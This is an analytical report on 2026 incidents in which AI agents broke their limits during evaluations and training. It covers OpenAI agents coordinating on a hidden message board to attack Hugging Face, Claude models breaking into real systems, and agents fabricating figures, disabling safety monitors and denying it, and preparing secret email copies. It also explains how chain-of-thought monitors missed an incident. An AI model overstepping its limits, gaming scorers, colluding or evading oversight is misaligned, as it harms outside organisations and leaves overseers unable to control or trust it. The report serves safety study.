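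Agents doing web research have also broken their restrictions. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that independent researchers found on an old German-language wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents apparently had a timed look-up task and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write on the wiki, where they shared answers and ways to get around their restrictions. The researchers believe these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

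Antena 3 reported in *Agenți AI scăpați de sub control au încercat să spargă site-uri guvernamentale* that Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, had traced similar activity on government websites. On June 17, agents looking for school statistics sent over 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including a failed attempt to get past its normal filters. On May 28 and June 9, agents sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for old divorce records, and 13 of the requests contained attack code. None of the attacks worked, and the data the agents wanted was already public. Transluce suspects that the agents came from OpenAI and Google but cannot be certain.

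These incidents come from several settings. The cases at Irregular and AISI happened during capability evaluations, and the one at Trajectory Labs happened during an alignment evaluation. The OpenAI agents that reached the internet through the package service in May were in training. The researchers who found the wiki posts cannot tell whether those agents were in training or being tested. The Department of Education data matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for web research, which led Transluce to think that somebody was scoring the agents on finding obscure facts. The match suggests an evaluation or training on similar questions, but does not prove either. As of August, AISI had seen no clear sign that the kind of activity in its own tests was also happening outside testing.

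### Two rates that cannot be compared

Anthropic and AISI both published enough to calculate a rate. Anthropic's was 6 runs out of 141,006, which is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. AISI's was 10 runs out of 122, or about 8%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% because there were so few runs. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two organisations were measuring different things.

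| | Anthropic's review | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006, across its hacking evaluations | 122, on two cyber ranges |
| What counted | Unauthorised access to real organisations' systems | Any unsanctioned action on the internet, whether or not it worked |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the runs that went wrong | On in all runs |
| Prompt | Denied internet access in the runs that went wrong | Named the permitted networks, but gave no rules for internet use |
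| Search | Retrospective review of old transcripts | Security alert, then software and experts checked the full set |

The denominator probably matters most in comparing Anthropic's rate with AISI's. Anthropic says Claude could have obtained internet access in its 141,006 runs, but the connection was not necessarily live in all of them, and Anthropic does not say in how many it was. The rate among runs with a live connection would be 0.6% if there were 1,000 of them, and 8%, the same as AISI's, if there were only 75. Even with a live connection, an agent may not turn to outside systems until it gets stuck. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude did so after failing to reach the simulated target.

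The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI's total includes failed attempts and actions such as opening accounts with outside services. AISI's rate would be much lower if it counted only successful intrusions, because its agents' most serious attempts failed. Anthropic's rate would probably be higher if it included runs in which an agent probed outside systems without getting in.

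The prompts could raise or lower the rate. An agent that believes it has no internet access has less reason to look for outside systems, but more reason to think that any it finds are simulated. The searches also differed. AISI used both software and experts to search 122 runs. Anthropic identified its three incidents within about a day of starting on a collection more than a thousand times larger, so its reviewers can hardly have read every transcript closely. They may have missed some cases, and Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September.

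AISI's 8% is also an average over models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. If AISI had given Mythos 5 half as many runs, the overall figure would probably have been much lower, even with every model behaving the same way. The confidence interval of 4% to 14% is also too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent, and some agents used what earlier agents had left behind.

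The third figure, from Irregular, is fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular does not give the number of incidents or simulations, so nobody outside the company can check the figure. None of the three figures measures how often AI products fail in ordinary use. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes this point about AISI's numbers.

### Why nobody knows the true number

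Most of these cases were discovered because somebody went back and checked. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Google learned of the May break-ins from Irregular at the end of July, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. The Department of Education heard about the June activity from Transluce in September and said it had seen no effect on its services. AISI and Epoch noticed unusual traffic themselves, but AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

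A developer may also find a case and decide not to publish it. Google thought its incidents did not require public disclosure because Gemini's safety mechanisms had eventually stopped the model. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that until Google confirmed the incidents, it had been one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. Under a rule like Google's, the public record would omit many cases in which an agent broke in and then stopped. Break-ins would therefore look rarer than they are, and agents in general would look worse behaved than they are.

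Some commentators suspected the opposite bias, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developers do have an interest in looking powerful, but this doesn't convincingly explain the record as a whole, because Google waited for a newspaper to report its cases, AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and outsiders found the wiki posts.

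OpenAI's later notifications suggest that the well-known cases are a small part of the total. Tom's Guide reported that by September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls, disrupted their online services or otherwise affected their websites. The figure includes possible effects and minor ones, such as agents leaving messages on public wikis, so it is not a count of break-ins. OpenAI was still conducting its review and expected to notify more organisations.

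The dates of the disclosures are a poor guide to whether such incidents are becoming more frequent. Most of the announcements came between July and October, but Anthropic's earliest incident was in April and Google's were in May. Part of the apparent surge reflects when companies started looking. Developers and evaluators have no common record that could show a trend. Such a record would need to use the same definition of an incident and the same kind of search every month, and to include the number of runs in which an agent could have reached a real system.

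## Why did the agents go beyond their tasks?

OpenAI and Anthropic each attribute their incidents to more than one cause. OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that worked for a very long time without giving up, and messages from other agents. Anthropic puts most weight on what it told Claude in its prompts. Nearly all the evidence about training also comes from the developers, because training was outside the remit of Wijk and colleagues.

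### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym requires an agent to attack a program through one specified vulnerability, but some of those vulnerabilities can't be exploited successfully. The agent that started the main message board had a task like this. The program threw away the data that the bug affected, so the bug could never reveal the flag.

In OpenAI's own evaluations, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most 15 of the 700 solved tasks, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

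Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. But Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Both figures could be right if models sometimes got the flag on those tasks another way.

This is the strongest statistical evidence for any of the causes, but it only explains why the agents started looking for another way to pass. An agent could instead have reported that the task was broken. Several thousand agents probably had an unsolved task, far more than used the board, though many of the others may never have found it.

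### What training rewarded

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If an attempt scores well using a method the designers did not intend, training makes that method more likely too.

In one example OpenAI found in its records, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version produced the same outputs. The agent noticed a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the hidden copy was stored, used the flaw to get the original, and copied it into its submission. The grader rewarded the submission, and training reinforced the steps that had produced it. A model might learn only that this one trick works, or it might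 learn to search for weaknesses in its environment whenever the ordinary work is difficult.

In another training task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time, so the post showed what the instruction asked for. OpenAI admits that the boundary is hard to draw in training, because developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut.

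OpenAI then reviewed the chains of thought from past training. Cheating had become more common over the runs that led to the incident, although most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Agents also increasingly probed outside the task's bounds during one of the runs that produced the research model. They were especially likely to do this when a tool or an internet connection was missing or broken. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate in that run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this happened because it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and they then cooperated without it too.

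The precursors in May are examples of this. On May 8, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the files through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. Four days later, another agent could not get a protein database file. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the service's storage asking for it. By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own. By May 26, agents had used information from the notes to help them reach the internet.

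The research model was in training during this period, so it may have learned that notes and forbidden connections were useful. It started a new message board two days after OpenAI replaced the package service and wiped the old messages.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not shown that the rewards caused the increase. A model also becomes more capable during training, so it might find more weaknesses even if no grader rewarded it for using them. A proper test would be to train a similar model without rewarding cheating and compare the two.

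Some experimental evidence suggests that cheating can spread into other behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025 on a model trained in real coding environments. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. OpenAI's agents behaved less badly in one respect. They often tried to deceive the automatic scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

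### Persistence

Agents that give up easily are of little use for long tasks, so developers train them to persist. For ExploitGym, OpenAI varied how much its agents could reason, and allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part in the message board.

That could mean that long reasoning makes an agent less careful about its limits, or that an agent that runs longer has more time to come across the board. Task difficulty also complicates the comparison, because an agent that solves its task can submit and stop, while one with an impossible task keeps going. Comparing agents on the same task, hour by hour, would help separate these effects.

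About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. That share could be further evidence that the training contributed, but it also depends on how many agents OpenAI ran on each model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, so an agent could join in without whatever was special about the research model's training.

### Other agents

Once the attack on Hugging Face gained momentum, nearly every agent on the board joined. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that recognised the attack was out of scope but then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

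Agents also pressured one another. One had promised to crash its own practice target as an experiment, which would almost certainly have made it fail its task. When it tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent hesitated because it would lose its remaining budget, then decided that the benefit to the group was greater. The investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

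Agents could also use the board to restrain each other. An agent that had found email credentials asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent appears to have dropped it. Both agents belonged to a group that was hacking, yet they treated the group as an authority on what was acceptable.

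Peer influence only partly explains why the attack grew so large. Of the 100 agents whose motives an AI reader labelled, 97 were interested in the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The surge also came after agents had shared a working method, so joining had become much easier as well as more popular. The agent that posted the first message had nobody to follow, and Anthropic describes no contact between agents in its three incidents.

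### A false belief about the environment

In three of the incidents, Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the same for a fourth incident, which happened in January, before the other three, and which Anthropic's first search had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

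That seems right about how Claude reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports finding no evaluation run inside the company's own sandbox tooling in which a model broke through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models did use gaps left by misconfiguration, but they didn't compromise anything outside. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts from training and many kinds of tests found no other incident as serious as the four. However, Claude did the second stage of reading, so the result depends partly on how well one Claude model judges the conduct of others.

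The false belief that it was in a simulation is a less convincing explanation of what Claude Mythos 5 did once it was online. The model had poor reasons for returning to that belief. It relied partly on the date on the systems' clocks, but a real computer would show the real date. It also did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for secure connections, but these were genuine and the model may simply not have known their names.

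The prompt gave Mythos 5 a better reason to believe in the simulation, but even the trouble of opening a registry account did not make it reconsider. If it stopped and the environment was simulated, it would lose some points on a test, but if it continued and the environment was real, it would attack strangers. Since it had already written that such an attack would be wrong, even a modest chance that the registry was real should have been enough to stop it. Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed the environment was simulated, but that belief also allowed it to finish its task, and we cannot tell from one transcript whether that affected its reasoning. Anthropic considers it a failing that Mythos 5 went to such lengths, whatever it believed.

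The explanation is even weaker for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic writes that the models that continued did so because they assumed the real system was part of the challenge. But according to Anthropic's more detailed account, Opus 4.7 argued this in only two of the four runs. The internal research model had also been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and it still stopped.

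### What OpenAI's agents knew

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such false belief. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. They checked this on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can show that agents understood the limit but not exactly how many did.

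The wording of the instructions may have mattered. The agents spent days trying to make a forbidden route look like the permitted one, which suggests that they treated the rule about the specified vulnerability mainly as information about the scorer. A prompt that also explained which systems belonged to other people, and why the agents had to leave them alone, might have worked better.

At least one agent noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and refused to take part. A few others limited what they did, but ethical doubts very rarely changed an agent's behaviour.

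No agent warned a person, though some raised their concerns on the message board. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered warning a person. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another saw nobody to tell ("We can notify? No user."). Neither looked for a way to report what it had found.

### How much the prompt and harness matter

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models with the harness and system prompt of a released product. In preliminary experiments, the product's set-up could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. In its report, OpenAI attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, its programming agent, in another.

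If the result holds up, the behaviour depends heavily on the setting and is not a fixed tendency of the model. Codex's system prompts encourage the agent to stay within bounds, and such a reminder may have a large effect. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so some of the improvement may come from agents having fewer opportunities to go beyond their tasks rather than from making better choices. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the result may not predict what agents would do over several days with a message board full of encouragement.

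Even if seven agents had taken part instead of 700, the attack might still have happened, because those seven could have included the one that found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way to make the company's servers disclose secrets.

Anthropic similarly thinks that Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. That is plausible for a model that misunderstood its situation, but OpenAI's agents had a clear rule about which vulnerability to use and worked hard to get around it.

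### Mistake, disregard or a separate goal

These causes can lead to three diagnoses. A model may be mistaken about its situation, in which case it should stop once it learns the truth. It may understand the limits and disregard them to finish its task. Or it may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Anthropic describes this last case as a model pursuing "its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example by protecting another model.

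| Case | Diagnosis that fits best | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal research model | Mistake about the situation | It broke into a real system before it noticed |
| Google's Gemini at Irregular | Mistake about the situation | Only Google's account supports the claim that it stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Mistake, which the model failed to re-examine | It may have believed what suited its task |
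| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistake at first, then disregard of known limits | In two runs it argued that the real company was part of the exercise |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Disregard of known limits | Investigators checked what the agents knew on small samples |
| Agents on Epoch AI's website | Disregard of known limits | The prompt ordered them never to give up |
| AISI's tests | Unclear | AISI has not established what the agents understood |

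None of these cases clearly involved an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic saw no evidence of this in its first three incidents, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass the test OpenAI had set.

The help that OpenAI's agents gave one another comes closest to showing agents pursuing a goal of their own. Some set up scripts to send the board information about the scorer after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer benefit. No developer had asked for this, and it sometimes endangered their assigned task. But the group was still trying to pass the same evaluation, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, so the behaviour looks more like misapplied teamwork than a separate goal.

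Still, getting a good score by any available means is itself a goal that developers do not want agents to have. One way to distinguish it from an ordinary effort to finish the task would be to watch what an agent does after it has passed. That was not possible in these evaluations, because submitting an answer ended the agent's run.

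## Are these incidents an early warning of a larger loss of control?

No agent in the 2026 cases clearly pursued a goal of its own, and the lasting damage was small. The incidents could still be an early warning, meaning evidence that should raise the estimated probability of a larger loss of control later. "Larger" here means that people could not end it within a few days by shutting down some machines. A warning can also prompt developers to prevent that loss of control, so the estimate assumes they carry on much as they did in mid-2026.

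### How evidence changes the odds

An incident can be alarming and badly handled without being an early warning. If people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't would both have predicted it, neither side has a reason to change its mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

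The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the larger event is coming, divided by its probability if the event is not. Suppose somebody starts with a 10% probability that the event is coming, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns three things in turn. All the numbers here are invented.

| What the person learns | Probability if the event is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
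|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with instructions to hack a practice target hack it | 95% | 95% | 1 | 10% |
| Agents break a limit that they have correctly stated | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| The next models break such limits less often | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 14% |

The successful hack, however skilful, isn't evidence for one view over the other, because it was equally likely under both. Most of the disagreement about the 2026 incidents is about which of their details are much more likely under one view than the other.

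People who agree on the ratio can still reach different conclusions if they start with different probabilities. A ratio of 3 raises a 1% probability to about 3%, and a 50% probability to 75%. Some people in the industry have high starting estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Hindustan Times. That is a personal judgement about a much worse event than the one defined above, and other people's starting estimates may differ from his by a factor of a hundred.

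### The case for yes

In late August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a personal capacity comparing the attack with the typical reward hacking that researchers had documented six months earlier. In those earlier cases, a single agent edited the tests that graded its work or opened an answer file that was off limits. In July, more than a thousand agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together on ways to fool the scorer, in projects that outlasted any one agent's run.

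Cotra wrote that, compared with those earlier cases, the attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. That figure is her rough sense of distance, not the probability of a takeover. Her point is that a second jump of the same size could give agents a reason to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thought agents would probably be capable of that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, but she did not forecast a takeover by then.

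Cotra compared a typical case from early 2026 with the most extreme case of the summer, which makes the jump look larger than the change in ordinary behaviour. Two cases are also weak evidence about whether the next jump will be as big. But she had read far more of the evidence than most commentators, and she had expected something much milder.

Her surprise alone does not make the attack an early warning, because the attack might have been equally unlikely under both views. The unplanned cooperation is a better candidate, because someone who thought of each agent as a tool working on its own task had little reason to expect agents to find one another, organise and give up their own scores for the group. It is weaker evidence than it first appears, though, because OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate.

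Cotra also worries that the next warning may be harder to see. The July agents tampered with records mainly to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. If later agents do hide, a year with few observed incidents will be weak evidence that they are under control.

Stuart Russell gives more weight to what happened inside OpenAI. He told the Hindustan Times summit that the company had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to agents that broke into Hugging Face and then came back. Russell's version oversimplifies, since OpenAI describes separate runs rather than one group returning. His point still holds, because agents did become administrators of systems that OpenAI relied on to run them. Russell also thinks such events could easily happen in financial markets, but he gave no example.

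Some developers have themselves acknowledged safety problems. In September, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). OpenAI makes its money from new models, so it had a reason not to write this, although a slowdown across the industry would also hold back its competitors. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the Hugging Face attack as the "first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

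Slow detection may be the strongest part of the case that these incidents are an early warning. People cannot stop an agent if they do not know what it is doing, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Anthropic missed its January incident for about seven months. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had classed two further incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. After the July attack, OpenAI announced monitoring that would judge an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step alone. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*) that he was surprised the company had not been doing this already.

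### The sceptics' objections

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejects the idea that the agents ran amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American, though it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in the same article that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even without malicious goals. He said hacking another company was plainly an unacceptable way to do the task.

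Much of this dispute is about a word, since both men think the agents cheated and neither thinks they had turned against OpenAI. But Woodward's objection explains part of what happened. An agent instructed to hack will look for weaknesses, so we can learn little from the July evidence about whether an agent with a different job would start looking for them. His objection explains the choice of victim less well, because agents wrote down that Hugging Face was outside their permitted scope and attacked it anyway. A hopeless task isn't the whole explanation either, because AISI found that in some of its July runs the agent went outside its scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

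Other sceptics blame the sandbox. The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments for programmers and AI agents, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a poorly built sandbox is easy to leave and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. Casper agrees that OpenAI's environment appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security start-up Abundant Security, thinks OpenAI should have found a way to cut the tests off from the outside world, though he acknowledges not knowing the details of the set-up.

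Coder and Abundant Security both have a commercial interest in persuading companies to take security more seriously, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument. Neither man argues that the models are harmless. The Coder executive accepts that leading models are good at hacking and can be dangerous, and Saxe expects people to look back on the incident as an "inflection point in AI safety".

The objection also proves less than it seems to. OpenAI's barrier may have been weak, but its agents got through it by finding a flaw that nobody had reported. If one of the best-funded AI companies could not contain these agents, there is some reason to doubt that it will contain more capable ones. How much the weakness should raise the odds of a larger loss of control depends on whether developers fix it, because a fault that keeps coming back is a better guide to the next ten years than one that disappears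 after a single summer.

Evaluators had also switched off safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about released products. AISI stresses that the public cannot get the models in the configurations it tested. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents, and that the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three.

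These incidents are better evidence about what could go wrong inside a developer, where models often run before all their protections are in place. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's chain of thought after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Such a monitor can therefore fail when an agent has reasoned its way to a false conclusion, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

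The objection that the agents' goals stayed within their tasks is harder to answer. Anthropic found that its models pursued nothing beyond their exercises and in some cases tried to stop. They never coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal their actions. AISI likewise thinks its agents acted to solve the challenge. If an agent's only goal is to pass a test, it has no use for the systems it has broken into once the test is over. Many accounts of a larger loss of control involve an agent that keeps going, protects itself and gathers resources.

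Nobody has shown that these agents tried to preserve themselves, and the July agents did roughly the opposite by risking their own runs to help the group. In December 2025, before any of the main cases, AISI reported that it had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI thought such an attempt would probably fail in real conditions, but the models' success rate on its tests of self-copying had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

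This should lower the odds somewhat, but less than it would if serious harm required self-preservation. The agents on OpenAI's message board came and went while their shared projects continued, and a later model used the tools they had left behind. Hindustan Times reports that researchers working with ROME, an agent model from Alibaba, noted in December 2025 that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside servers. Mining cryptocurrency is a way to gather resources and not an obvious step in most tasks, so it could suggest a lasting goal, but a single strange habit picked up in training could also explain it.

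### Does it happen outside security tests?

If the incidents came mainly from telling agents to hack, similar behaviour should be rare in ordinary work. In August, AISI could not point to any clear sign of it outside testing. OpenAI's later disclosures make that position much harder to defend.

On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. In one case, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found somebody's exposed access key and used it without permission. When this didn't produce the figures, the model made them up and presented them as real. In another, a user had asked for a list of large lakes with a browser citation. The model worked out the correct answer with a program, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file.

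Other reports were about the summaries that agents write for themselves when a task outgrows their working memory. An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to 27 of these summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model told themselves to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI cautioned that these were individual instances and did not show how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

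The October cases came closer to the central worry about control. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that two OpenAI agents doing internal programming jobs switched off or weakened the tools meant to catch misbehaviour, and that one of them then denied it. Neither job was a security test. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. If they were too eager, clearer instructions would solve much of the problem. A tendency to evade monitoring would be a much stronger warning of a larger loss of control, because it would make monitoring less reliable just where developers depend on it most.

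The strangest case is the one OpenAI disclosed on November 18. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a document about health and fitness priorities during a training run in October. The agent replaced its long history with a summary. The summary was accurate, but the agent then went looking for a program about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it could not find one, it assumed a colleague had reset the environment. It then prepared scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the scripts, and they never ran.

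This case gives some evidence to each side. The agent had no instruction to attack, no impossible task and no other agents urging it on, and what it prepared had nothing to do with its job. That is evidence against the idea that such conduct always serves the assigned task. But the agent seems to have been confused about its job, and a more competent one would probably have carried on with the fitness document. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is not sure of the cause but suspects a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads). The monitoring also worked this time, which should count a little in the developers' favour.

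A broader count of incidents is less helpful. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported cases, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, against an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The rise is small, and reports would probably have increased after the Hugging Face news even if agents had behaved as before. With about eleven reported a day, most must also be far milder than the attack on Hugging Face.

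The sceptics have lost ground on this point, because in ordinary work agents do ignore limits, use credentials that are not theirs and conceal what they have done. But nobody has reported anything from ordinary work close to the scale of what happened in July. That scale may require a hacking task, a huge budget and hundreds of agents. If so, the sceptics are right about the scale, and the other side is right that the underlying behaviour also occurs in ordinary work.

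### Do newer models behave better?

Incidents like those in 2026 could prove temporary if each generation of models behaves better than the last. The only sign of such improvement in July was that, of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped. The company's later experiments weaken that evidence.

Anthropic restarted its models from various points in the incident transcripts. The internal research model, which had stopped in the real incident, carried on attacking in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped only by luck. Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that the models had attacked because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and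 admits that it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The evidence of improvement comes from a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so they might behave better in a real one. But Mythos 5 had also stated that its environment was simulated when it was on the real internet. Anthropic also considers Mythos 5 an outlier, so part of the drop may just be a return to normal.

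OpenAI reports a much larger improvement. In its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks and so has a reason to stress them, but it fairly complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less flattering outside results. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

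AISI's results support the opposite view. Before Astra's release, the institute tested whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install. The models worked in a sandbox with a simulated outside world and no internet access, and AISI had switched off their cyber classifiers. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra first received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. It then chose a piece of third-party software, invented identities, built trust with harmless contributions and got a reviewer to accept malicious code.

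Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

These figures reflect both willingness and skill, because a model has to be willing and able to complete a supply-chain attack. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so the figures do not show that it is almost five times as willing to misbehave. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it could not finish an attack. Comparing how often each model started an attack would separate willingness from skill. The summary of failed attempts also made the permitted routes look closed to Astra, so the 29.2% rate does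 not describe how it behaves in ordinary work or even in ordinary hacking tests.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, an improvement on the older models, which never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A refusal from a person might well have stopped it, but treating the reply as approval looks uncomfortably like the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.

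In both Anthropic's and AISI's tests, a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently, and it is hard to know in which direction. AISI names this as the main weakness of its results, but judges it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Developers can also build a test around a known failure more easily than they can anticipate a new one. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within its scope, and they gave no warning of what happened. Better results on tests designed after the incidents may therefore mean that developers have fixed the specific failure rather than the general problem.

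An increase in ability can outweigh even a real improvement in behaviour. On December 1 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a success as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and their median times as 42.6 and 15.4 hours. The network had no human defenders, several of its protections were off or out of date, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

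The danger depends on what an agent can do when it breaks a limit as well as on how often it breaks one. A model that goes out of bounds a third as often as its predecessor is not clearly safer if it succeeds several times as often when it tries. Published tests also give conflicting results on whether the newest models stay within their limits more often, so improvement across generations is so far only weak reassurance.

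### How many separate warnings are there?

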